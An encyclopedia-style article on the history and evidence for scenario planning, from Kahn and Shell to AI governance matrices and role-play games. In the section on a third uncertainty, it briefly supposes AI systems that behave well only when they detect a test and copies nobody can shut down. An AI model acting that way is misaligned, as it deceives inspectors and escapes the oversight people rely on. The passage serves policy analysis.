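# Scenario planning and its use for AI futures

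## From RAND to Shell: how scenario planning began, 1950s to 1970s

Scenario planning means preparing decisions by working through several possible futures instead of one expected future. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold. It is meant to be plausible, but not necessarily the most likely outcome. A forecast is a checkable statement of what will happen or how probable it is. "Oil will cost $10 a barrel in 1975" is a forecast, and so is "there is a 30 percent chance of $10 oil in 1975". A story in which oil-producing governments cut output, the price rises fivefold and half-built refineries are no longer needed is a scenario, and a company can learn from it even if none of it happens. Planners use a set of scenarios to look for robust options, which do acceptably well in all or most of them. They also look for signposts, which are observable events that show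 which scenario the world is moving towards.

Military and business planners developed scenario planning between the 1950s and the 1970s. Governments, institutes and AI researchers now apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and to transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Planners can't estimate the probability of AGI from past cases because there are none, and laws, security measures and investments take years to prepare. Nuclear war planners faced much the same difficulty in the 1950s.

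### Kahn and nuclear war

Herman Kahn was a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that advised the US Air Force and now also writes scenarios about AI. He told short stories about how hostile nations might come to use nuclear weapons. The screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios", according to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's strategy+business profile of a later planner. Many people found this work immoral. In the Hudson Institute's *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, Kahn replied that such critics resembled ancient kings who punished messengers for bad news, which slowed the news without changing it.

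In 1961 Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank outside New York. Two years later he edited a report for the Pentagon, *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (Kahn, Allen and colleagues, 1963), which explains what the stories were for. It starts from the problem that nobody can test nuclear deterrence realistically, because it has to work without a single failure. Analysts therefore had to study events even though each specific version of them seemed implausible.

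In the report's example, most American analysts, when asked how a thermonuclear war would most likely start, put first an inadvertent war growing out of a very tense crisis. A deliberate Soviet strike in a crisis came second, and a deliberate American one third. A deliberate Soviet strike in a time of calm came fifth of six. Yet Kahn and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of professional attention in the 1950s had gone to that fifth possibility, and nearly all the rest to the fourth. The percentages are their impressions, but the ranking came from more or less formal polls, some of which Kahn had helped to run at RAND. Kahn and his colleagues gave scenarios and war games part of the credit for later correcting this imbalance.

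A scenario in this sense was a hypothetical sequence of events with branching points, where a critical choice could change what happened next. Writing one forced analysts to deal with details they could avoid in abstract argument, such as how a particular leader's temperament might affect a military decision. It also supplied artificial case histories in a field with almost no real ones. Kahn and colleagues denied that scenarios were predictions and argued that errors of detail might not matter much. For example, a planner who had worked through the problems of a strong nuclear-armed France in 1975 might find that France was weak by then but that Italy or Japan posed much the same problems.

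They also acknowledged the defects of scenarios. A scenario by one writer carries that writer's bias, and nobody can test it against events until its date is close, and sometimes not even then. Most scenarios were internally inconsistent, and even more were incomplete. For example, a writer would specify Soviet missile forces in detail but leave out Soviet agriculture without checking whether it mattered. As a partial remedy, they first built whole "alternative future worlds", with titles such as "Mostly Peaceful and Prosperous" and "Communism on the March", and then set the stories inside them. Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) was more abstract. Kahn called its ladder of 44 rungs, from crisis to all-out war, a "generalised (or abstract) scenario" (quoted in Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*).

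### The surprise-free projection

By the mid-1960s Kahn had moved from studying war to studying society at large. Kahn and Wiener's article *The Next Thirty-Three Years* (1967) set out the approach of their book *The Year 2000*. They began with thirteen long-term trends that they expected to continue, including urbanisation, rising affluence and a growing capacity for mass destruction. From these they projected population, output and similar quantities. They called the result "surprise-free" because it seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. It differed from a naive extrapolation, which gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000. The surprise-free figure, which allowed for what demographers then expected, was 6.4 billion.

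They expanded the projection into a "Standard World" and then developed eight "canonical variations" in three groups: two worlds in which nations were more integrated, three in which they were more inward-looking, and three in greater disarray. Variations within a group differed in, for instance, whether Communism was fading or dynamic.

Kahn and Wiener knew the weakness of this approach. They listed the main events of 1900–1933 and 1933–1966, including both world wars, and granted that someone speculating in 1900 or 1933 probably would not have predicted most of them. They wrote that a surprise-free thirty-three years would itself be very surprising. Yet all eight of their variations kept the same ten major powers, with few if any frontier changes among the older nations, and the Standard World had a Soviet Union of 350 million people in 2000. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, which shows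 that a set of scenarios can look wide and still share an assumption that fails.

The article also doesn't clearly separate scenarios from forecasts. It forecasts that innovation will "almost certainly" occur in one hundred areas by 2000, including home computers, pocket phones, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light the ground at night.

### Shell's first scenarios, and why they failed

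Companies took up scenario planning because they had lost faith in their forecasts. In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) traces the method from nuclear planning to business and describes corporate planners of the late 1960s who thought their models merely extrapolated from recent figures. Energy companies had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because forecasts predicted growth, and they ended up with too much capacity.

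According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch/Shell, went to Kahn for help. Wilson finished his scenarios first. They described four futures for the American consumer market, and he gave them rough probabilities. Wack, who became the more famous of the two, did not assign probabilities to his.

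In 1965, Shell installed a computerised system, the Unified Planning Machinery, which planned the business six years ahead on the assumption that past trends would continue. Wack (1985) recounts in *Scenarios* that later studies, looking ahead to 1985 and 2000, concluded that the oil market would switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market. They also concluded that Middle East producers would not let their output rise to the peak that demand implied. If so, the six-year plans were based on incorrect figures.

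Wack, then at Shell's French company, tried using scenarios there to explore whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured its national companies. Combining the possible answers gave four scenarios, an early example of the two-by-two matrix that consultants later sold. The result disappointed him because combining obvious uncertainties led to obvious, conflicting strategies and gave no help in choosing between them.

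The London planners had the same problem in 1971. Their four scenarios were consistent, quantified and reasonably wide-ranging, but top management could do nothing with them. Scenario I was the surprise-free future, taken almost unchanged from the old planning system. In Scenario II, the producing governments tripled their tax take in 1975, when an agreement signed in Teheran was due for renegotiation, and economic growth and oil demand fell as a result. In Scenario III, economic growth halved. In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power replaced some oil.

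The managers were used to uncertainty, although Wack says that many planners blamed them for disliking it. They routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on a drilling site without knowing what lay underneath. For those decisions they could draw on geological theory, surveys and comparable rock formations, but the scenarios presented uncertainties without any basis for judging them.

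### Separating the predetermined from the uncertain

Wack's remedy was to sort the driving forces, the trends and actors that shape the outcome a planner cares about. Some are predetermined elements, developments already under way that will appear in every scenario. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, people can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Other driving forces are critical uncertainties, which matter greatly and could go more than one way.

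Shell's planners asked what the government of each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink relative to its output within a few years, so Iran would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had the oil but could not usefully spend the income, and its government could not justify politically producing the 20 million barrels a day that oil companies hoped for by 1985. The planners concluded that no country had both ample reserves and an ample need for money, so none had a motive to supply everything the importers wanted. Meanwhile, demand for imports was growing faster. American oil production had peaked, American natural gas levelled off in 1972, and Japan's oil demand was growing by some 20 percent a year.

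Put together, these facts made a sellers' market look predetermined. Its date, the height of the price and the response of governments remained uncertain.

In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family supply failed around the 1975 renegotiation and prices rose substantially. The three versions differed in whether private enterprise dealt with the shortage, governments did, or nobody did. In the B family enough oil somehow turned up, and its purpose was to show managers what they would have to believe in order to carry on as usual. B1 needed ten years of low growth, which no electorate would stand for. B2 had everyone behaving with great foresight, and Wack admits that it was artificial. B3, the "three-miracles" scenario, needed all of the following:

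- Explorers had to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30 percent for each province. If the finds were independent, three provinces alone would bring the joint chance down to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, under 3 percent.
- Producing countries had to run down their reserves at the consumers' convenience and bank money they could not spend, while inflation ate it.
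- No war, accident or spike in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to cover it.

Wack firmly opposed assigning probabilities to scenarios, yet this argument relies on probability, and he also calls the A family the most likely outcome. Much of what people admire in the Shell work is a well-reasoned forecast of where events were heading, with scenarios covering what the planners could not know.

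### What Shell did before and after October 1973

Shell's management was persuaded enough to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. It also had its major refining and marketing companies test their strategies against two of the A scenarios. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, and that managers in the rest had enjoyed the presentations but carried on as before.

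He concluded that the scenarios had been badly designed. Managers rely on a mental model of how the business works when they make decisions, and the planners now set out to change that model. The 1973 scenarios dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain. Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. For managers who still hoped for a delay, the planners added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late. Shell could use these to measure how much it would regret having prepared too soon.

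The planners also tailored their message to each audience. They told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. Kleiner reports in strategy+business a warning that oil could go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and says that parts of Shell began making ordinary cost savings despite resistance.

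In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and by 1975 the price of oil had reached about $13 a barrel. Shell's planners had predicted the rise but expected it about two years later. Wack writes that the embargo convinced the remaining doubters, and that he and his colleagues appreciated the power of their scenarios only then, because managers from Finland to New Zealand already knew what "the rapids" meant. Shell was already decentralised by the standards of the large oil companies, and it decentralised further so that each national company could adapt to its own market.

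### Did scenarios make Shell a leader?

In the usual account, scenarios lifted Shell from the back of the oil industry to the front. In Kleiner's version, *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil majors for its weak finances in the late 1960s, but it became one of the industry's two breakout leaders. Kleiner credits the energy-crisis scenarios in particular with helping Shell prosper more than its rivals.

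For that to hold, Shell must have foreseen the crisis better than other companies did. Wilkinson and Kupers looked for evidence of this while writing a history of Shell's scenarios, and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work. In *Living in the Futures* (2013), they report "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, and describe a mythology around the 1970s oil crises. Their concession carries some weight because one had worked on Shell's scenario team and the other had been a Shell executive. Kleiner's own account supports their finding, since he says everybody in the industry knew that the old oil regime was about to end and nobody was prepared to do anything.

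Perhaps, then, Shell's advantage was that it acted sooner. The evidence for this comes from Wack, who also reported that two thirds of decision centres were not acting. Shell's loose structure is a rival explanation, because it predated the scenarios and would have helped in any shock that hit each country differently. Exxon was the other breakout leader, and Kleiner does not credit scenarios for its success. Shell also disregarded several of its later scenarios, and Kleiner mentions expensive failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s as a result.

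Still, Shell's managing directors had already considered a comparable case when the embargo came, and the historian Keetie Sluyterman, cited by Wilkinson and Kupers, thinks Shell was perhaps quicker than others to catch on to changes. That is useful to a company, but neither Wack nor Kleiner compares Shell with similar firms to show that it made Shell richer. The method's later popularity is not good evidence of this either, since Fosbrook attributes its acceptance in business largely to the charisma of its practitioners.

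### More formal methods of the same period

Specialists call the Kahn and Wack tradition "intuitive logics." Planners in this tradition use reasoned judgment about causes to build scenarios and usually don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, but others wanted a more formal procedure.

While Kahn was at RAND, Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Etudes Prospectives in France and developed a method called *la prospective*. Its scenarios were "normative", as the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning* puts it, and served to guide public policy. The planner picks a desirable future and reasons back to what would bring it about. The political writer Bertrand de Jouvenel worked along similar lines. Kahn also reasoned backwards. The 1963 report starts from a conventional war between the United States and Brazil in 1985 and looks for the least implausible path to it. But Kahn chose end points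 that were interesting, whether or not they were desirable, as Berger's were. Shell's planners kept statements about what ought to happen out of their scenarios.

Michel Godet later gave la prospective a set of working tools. Planners list the variables in a system and score, in a grid, how strongly each one directly influences each of the others. Suppose a fuel tax influences car use with a score of 2, car use influences air quality with a score of 3, and the tax has no direct influence on air quality. Multiplying the grid by itself gives the tax an indirect influence on air quality of 2 × 3 = 6. In this way, planners can find that a variable that looked minor strongly affects the system through another variable. The scores are opinions, so the results show only what those opinions imply together. The planners then list the actors, with each one's aims and its means of putting pressure on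 the others.

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised **morphological analysis** as a general way of searching for solutions to problems with many dimensions. According to the website OPAnalytics, it was adapted to scenarios for war games. The analyst lists the factors and the possible states of each, then strikes out combinations whose states cannot exist together. Five factors with three states each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. If one state of the first factor is incompatible with one state of the second, the analyst strikes out every combination that contains both. The other three factors can each take any of their three states, so this removes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations and leaves 216.

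Checking pairs saves more work as the problem grows. Ten factors with three states each give 59,049 combinations, far too many to read, but only 405 pairs of states to check. However, checking pairs misses contradictions that appear only when three factors are combined. Fast-growing oil demand can go with low prices if output is ample, restricted output can go with low prices if demand is weak, and fast-growing demand can go with restricted output if prices are high. Each pair passes the check, but fast-growing demand, restricted output and low prices are impossible together.

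Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, whom Millett describes as colleagues of Kahn's at RAND, added probabilities to scenario planning through cross-impact analysis. Experts first estimate the probability of each event by itself, then make conditional forecasts by estimating how that probability would change if another event occurred.

These answers constrain one another, which makes checking possible. Let A be a large cut in output by producer governments and B a doubling of the oil price. An expert gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.4, and says that if A happens B rises to 0.7. The overall probability of B has to be the average of its probability with A and without A, weighted by how likely each case is:

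0.4 = (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × P(B if not A))

The first product is 0.21, which leaves 0.19, and 0.19 divided by 0.7 is about 0.27. The expert must therefore believe that without a cut the chance of a doubling is about 27 percent. If the expert's honest answer is 40 percent, the overall figure for B would have to be 0.49, and one of the estimates has to change. The same numbers give a probability for each of the four possible scenarios:

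| | Price doubles | Price does not double |
|---|---|---|
| **Output cut** | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| **No output cut** | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Millett worked for decades with a large-scale version at Battelle, an American research institute. It took up to 24 factors with two to four states each. A program used the experts' cross-impact values to push each starting probability towards 1 or 0, then ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they occurred. Millett argued that probabilities are useful because managers drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to be the ones they want to happen, and because giving a probability makes people state assumptions they would otherwise keep to themselves. Wack's side replied that a number looks like a prediction, that it draws attention to one scenario, and that teams can agree on a plausible story far more easily than on its odds.

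Millett sold the analytical method and Wack's successors sold the intuitive one, so both sides had a financial interest in the debate. The work required by the analytical method probably did as much as argument to decide between them. With 24 factors of three states each, the full matrix has 4,968 cells for experts to fill in. Millett concedes that probabilities usually take more time and research than a scenario workshop allows, and that very few analysts ever used them. Most consultants instead cut the number of factors to two.

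## The two-by-two matrix and the tests of whether scenarios help, 1980s to 2026

The two-by-two matrix combines two factors, each with two outcomes, into four scenarios, few enough for a management team to discuss in a day. Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario work at Shell after Wack, popularised it in his book *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher, recommended scenarios to managers as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision in his *Sloan Management Review* article *Scenario planning* (1995). A few psychologists have tested whether this remedy works.

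### Building a matrix

Imagine a government that is considering a licence for AI developers. Nobody could start a training run above a fixed amount of computing power without one. Its planners would work through seven steps:

1. They fix the decision and the date. The government must decide next year, and the stories run to 2035. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, advise looking further ahead and more widely than the organisation's ordinary plans do.
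2. They list the driving forces, such as chip supply, electricity, rivalry between the United States and China, public opinion, the pace of AI progress and the number of organisations able to build the strongest models.
3. They rank each force by importance and by uncertainty, which separates the predetermined elements from the critical uncertainties.
4. They cross two critical uncertainties. Here, capabilities progress slowly or fast, and control of the strongest AI is concentrated in a few companies or dispersed among many.
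5. They write a story for each cell, explaining how the world gets there from today.
6. They test each option in all four stories.
7. They choose signposts.

The licence does very differently from cell to cell:

| | Control concentrated | Control dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Inspectors have four companies to visit and years to learn how. The licence works well. | Inspectors have time, but spend it on hundreds of small developers whose models pose little danger. |
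| **Fast progress** | Inspectors know whom to visit, but new models outgrow their tests. The licence helps if the agency can act within weeks. | Cheaper training puts dangerous models below the threshold, and developers abroad never apply. The licence fails. |

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, call an investment contingent if it is useful in some scenarios and wasteful in others. By that standard the licence is contingent, because it depends on control staying concentrated. Hiring the inspectors is closer to robust, since a government could use people who understand AI in any of the four cells. A good signpost would be how many months a freely downloadable model takes to match the best closed one, because a shrinking gap means control is dispersing.

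Signposts need regular review. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe how the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had 15 experts rate about 100 signals every quarter and debate the 20 to 30 most relevant.

### What a third uncertainty changes

The table leaves out whether AI systems stay under human control. Adding that question gives eight scenarios and changes some of the verdicts. Slow progress with concentrated control looked like the best case for a licence. But if the systems behave well only when they detect a test, inspectors will approve models with the same hidden flaw at all four companies, and hospitals and armies will then trust those models. The main danger of dispersal also changes, from misuse by some of the people who control the systems to nobody being able to shut down every copy once people lose control.

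Planners who use only the four cells still have to assume something about human control in each story, and unless somebody raises the matter, they will probably assume the same thing in all four. Kahn and Wiener similarly kept the same ten major powers in all eight of their variations. The two chosen uncertainties may also depend on each other. If fast progress takes computing power that only a few companies can afford, fast progress with dispersed control is unlikely, but it still gets one of the four cells.

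Adding axes soon makes the method unmanageable by hand, since five uncertainties give 32 stories. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) automate the work in *Polyscene*. The analyst lists the actors, their goals, the possible events and what must be true before each event can happen. The analyst also names a concern, such as trade, and the driving forces that distinguish one future from another. A program then searches all chains of events up to a set length. It discards those in which actors' actions serve none of their own goals, those that leave the concern unchanged, and those that end in the conventional future. It keeps one story for each remaining combination of outcomes, so the set is as varied as the model allows.

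Abdelwahed and his colleagues' main example starts from news records up to 1 January 2021 and covers six countries. The countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Chains of up to five events lead to eight of these combinations, and five pairs are at war in at least one of the eight. By January 2026 three of those five pairs had exchanged strikes: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs fought. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars about 2 percent of the time. However, Abdelwahed and his colleagues already knew about the wars when they published the model, and they offer the result as an illustration, not a test. The chains can also be odd. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help.

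The program can't use anything the analyst left out. In a second example, about shipping, it missed the cargo that crossed Panama by rail during the 2024 drought because the model contained no railway. It could handle 32 AI scenarios as easily as four, but they would cover human control only if somebody had listed it as a driving force.

### Confidence and uncertainty

Schoemaker had some experimental support for his claim about overconfidence. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he asked MBA students to put ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as profit margin and market share. The ranges widened after the students used scenarios. But when he asked for reasons why an extreme outcome might occur, the ranges sometimes shrank, because people found their own reasons hard to believe.

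In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 subjects read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario seems to have made people more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios left them just as confident as one.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because the MBA students knew their subject better. The experiments also measured different things, one the range of outcomes subjects considered possible and the other their confidence in their own forecasts. A manager could go from "sales of 90 to 110, and I'm fairly sure" to "80 to 130, and I'm very sure". Kuhn and Sniezek drew this distinction themselves, and the number and type of scenarios did affect their subjects'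 uncertainty. So both results may be right, since people can widen their range without becoming less confident in their forecasts.

### Field studies with transport experts

Students with no real decision to make are a poor substitute for executives, so Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. Each answered a questionnaire, read one scenario, and spent the morning discussing it with others who had read the same one. They used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and to veto the wasteful ones. In the afternoon everyone saw all the scenarios and then answered the questionnaire again.

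Experts changed 55.1 percent of 343 judgments at a state transport department and 69.5 percent of 285 at an ocean port, either by switching between yes and no or by becoming more or less confident. Overall confidence hardly changed, and at the port it averaged 0.811 before and 0.814 after.

The large percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's real advice. The port questionnaire had seven levels of confidence, and a shift of one level counted as a change. People who answer such a questionnaire twice within a week will often shift by one level even if they haven't worked through a scenario in between.

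Noise can't so easily explain the direction of the changes. Halfway through the port workshop, experts had worked with only one scenario. Of the judgments they had changed about investments useful in that scenario, 62.9 percent had become more favourable, compared with 47.2 percent of changed judgments overall. For wasteful investments, 68.6 percent had become less favourable, compared with 52.8 percent overall. The comparison is partly circular, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful. Still, it suggests that reading a single scenario makes people favour whatever suits it, which is a reason to use more than one. Experts who began with the highest confidence changed only about 36 percent of their judgments.

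In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts recommended whether to commit money to specific projects or keep it more flexible. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent of 351 recommendations, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. This is the most encouraging result for scenario planners, although the questionnaire pointed out which options were flexible, and some of the experts may have guessed which answer was expected. Schoemaker and Phadnis later told managers that the scenarios "led them toward flexible approaches", without mentioning that half the recommendations were still for the least flexible option.

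### When scenarios made decisions worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students the past 20 weeks of demand figures for six phones and tablets. The students had to forecast the next week's demand and divide 750 units of production among the products. A third of them saw only the figures. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language.

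Goodwin and his colleagues generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a steady 125 units, so the right forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those given mild scenarios and 23.4 for those given strong ones. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions, with expected sales of 628 units in the mild group and 643 in the strong group, against 665 for students without scenarios. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with a statistical program's, the groups no longer differed significantly, which suggests that the bad forecasts had caused the bad decisions.

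People tend to read too much into the latest figure in a series, and scenarios made this worse when students forecast the steadier series. For each unit that last week's demand was above average, their forecasts rose by about 1.06 units without scenarios and 1.52 with them. Students apparently believed whichever scenario matched the latest movement and ignored the other. The scenarios didn't cure overconfidence either, since nearly all the students in every group underestimated how much demand varied. Students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness, so participants' satisfaction with a workshop is poor evidence that it improved their decisions.

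The stories in this experiment had no bearing on demand, whereas real planners hope to write stories that do. The experiment was also about next week, the kind of question for which statistical forecasts work best. But the students' habit of picking the story they liked would be just as harmful over thirty years. Reading several stories can also distort judgment of each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people's forecasts for a best or worst case depended on whether they had also seen the opposite case, even though each case describes a separate possible world.

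### Long stories and their probabilities

A good scenario is detailed, and every detail makes it less likely to come true. If a story about fast AI progress has ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before, the probability of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because its steps explain one another. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For example, "a leading AI company halts training after its model causes a blackout" may sound likelier than "a leading AI company halts training", although the second covers halts for any reason, including a blackout.

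Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked experts' forecasts for almost 20 years, found that scenario exercises could make experts' probabilities add up to more than 1. Collins summarises this result from Tetlock's 2005 book in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Asked simply whether Canada would break up, experts gave probabilities that added up to 1. Tetlock then divided the question into detailed routes involving separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. The total was 2.09 among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds.

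Scaling the probabilities back down so that they add up to 1 doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert first gives secession a 20 percent chance. After considering the separate routes, she assigns a total of 0.9 to those that end in secession and 1.1 to the rest. Scaling these totals down gives secession a 45 percent chance. After this adjustment, the foxes in Tetlock's exercise were no more accurate than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything and whom the foxes normally beat. Collins concludes that the exercise confused the foxes and failed to open the minds of the hedgehogs.

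Schoemaker had defended scenarios in 1993 on the grounds that they exploit the conjunction fallacy to counteract overconfidence. A manager who puts the chance of a price collapse at 2 percent when it should be 10 may raise the estimate to 10 or 12 after reading a vivid account of one. This could work, but the two errors need not be the same size. Scenarios led the foxes, who were already considering many possibilities, to adjust their estimates too far, and hardly changed the estimates of the hedgehogs, who needed the correction.

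The problem may lie partly in how people use scenarios, since training can address it. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but also to avoid overpredicting change and to keep the probabilities of rival outcomes from adding up to more than 1. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

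Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, which here runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5. Over the first year's 85 questions, forecasters with scenario training beat those with no training, and those with probability training beat both. The differences were small. Among people working alone, average scores in a question's first week were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the second year the team dropped the scenario module.

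Each module took about 45 minutes, so the study did not test a full scenario exercise. Nobody interviewed managers, wrote stories over several weeks or tested a strategy, and the questions stayed open for about 100 days on average rather than 30 years. The scenario module also contained much advice about probability, which may account for some of its benefit. Even so, this is the only large randomised comparison here that scored people's forecasts against real events, and it favours teaching probability over teaching scenarios.

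### Scenarios inside organisations

Companies mostly want to know whether scenario planning improves their performance. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study that linked its use to faster growth and higher profits, but they note that stronger companies may simply be more likely to adopt it. Schoemaker called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal" in 2004. He was also one of the six editors who introduced a special issue of *California Management Review* in 2026. In that issue, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) refers to scenario planning's "proven advantages", but the issue's two studies of organisations give a more mixed picture.

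In the first, Wade and colleagues read the public climate reports of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. Australia is making such reporting mandatory. Most of the companies said little about how they had built their scenarios, what they had assumed or how the results had affected strategy, and only some reported concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. The scenarios used such different temperatures and data that investors could hardly compare them. These differences also made it easy for a company to pick a flattering future. Some companies had left the work to consultants, so their own managers may have learned little. Requiring companies to publish scenarios evidently doesn't ensure that they use them, though a board may do more with its scenarios than it publishes.

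Voluntary exercises can also fail. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American water utility whose planners wrote varied scenarios of supply and demand and gave them to operational managers, most of whom did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few were interested. At a transport company, the team that had written scenarios for electric trucks hesitated to show them to top management because it feared they would look like fiction. Schoemaker and Phadnis's example of success is Alchemy, a chemical producer that tested its Asian supply chain against four scenarios in about 2011. By 2014, the initiatives that suited most scenarios were going smoothly, and Alchemy was suspending those that suited only one. However, its leaders had prioritized the first group from the start.

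The second study in the special issue is about NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, which runs human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre became an "integrator" linking NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre in its traditional role.

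The integrator idea came up again in discussions during and after the retreat. The centre later formed alliances with industry, appointed a chief technologist and adopted some of the scenario team's vocabulary. In their study, González and Heracleous credit the scenario process with starting this change. Their account relies largely on the experience of a researcher who had spent more than thirty years inside NASA, and it does not compare Johnson with a similar centre that did not use scenarios. Private companies later flew astronauts for NASA, so Johnson would have needed to work with them regardless of what its planners wrote in 2005.

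## Scenario reports, role-play games and contests about AI, 2010s to 2026

Writers of scenarios about advanced AI have to choose how to develop them. The Millennium Project surveyed hundreds of experts, players of Intelligence Rising acted out scenarios, and the Future of Life Institute held a public contest. The UK Government Office for Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, which rules out combinations of conditions that cannot occur together. Each method shapes its results, sometimes so strongly that an apparent finding about the future is only a result of the exercise's rules.

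### Surveying experts about work in 2050

In *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), the Millennium Project, an international think tank founded in 1996, considers how AI and other technologies could change work by the middle of the century. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that published some of the results, the work ran from 2014 to 2019. More than 300 people from 45 countries first took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The Project then drafted its scenarios, and more than 450 people worked on the drafts in three further Delphi rounds. According to Erwin, in *Additional Reading*, the participants included artists and engineers as well as economists and AI professionals.

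This produced three scenarios: a middling future, "It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag"; a bad one, "Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair"; and a hopeful one, "If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualizing Economy". Participants in national workshops then discussed what to do, and experts in five more Delphi surveys rated possible actions by effectiveness and feasibility.

A good, a bad and a mixed future are easy to remember, but readers are tempted to treat the mixed one as the forecast. Delphi surveys measure what experts think after hearing from one another, and experts can agree and still be wrong. Some of their answers are wishes. For example, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *2050* reports that 60 percent of experts favoured a basic income, which shows what they want but not whether it would work. The ratings of actions have the same limit, because they record advice that a government may not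 take.

### Acting out a race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as an unstructured role-play exercise by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a later version for eight players in four teams: the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each government team has a president and a defence chief, and each company team has a chief executive and the head of its AI lab.

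Each turn covers one or two years. The players negotiate and choose secret and public actions, and then the facilitator tells them how the world has changed. Technology advances along a tree in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. Teams commit units of "AI talent" to research or products and roll one die for each unit. If a project succeeds when any die shows a six, for example, one unit gives a 17 percent chance of success and four units give 52 percent. Players therefore have good reason to poach researchers from one another.

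For most other moves, such as taxing a company, regulating data or stealing a rival's research, the facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with the help of a random number. Avin and colleagues ask players to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening.

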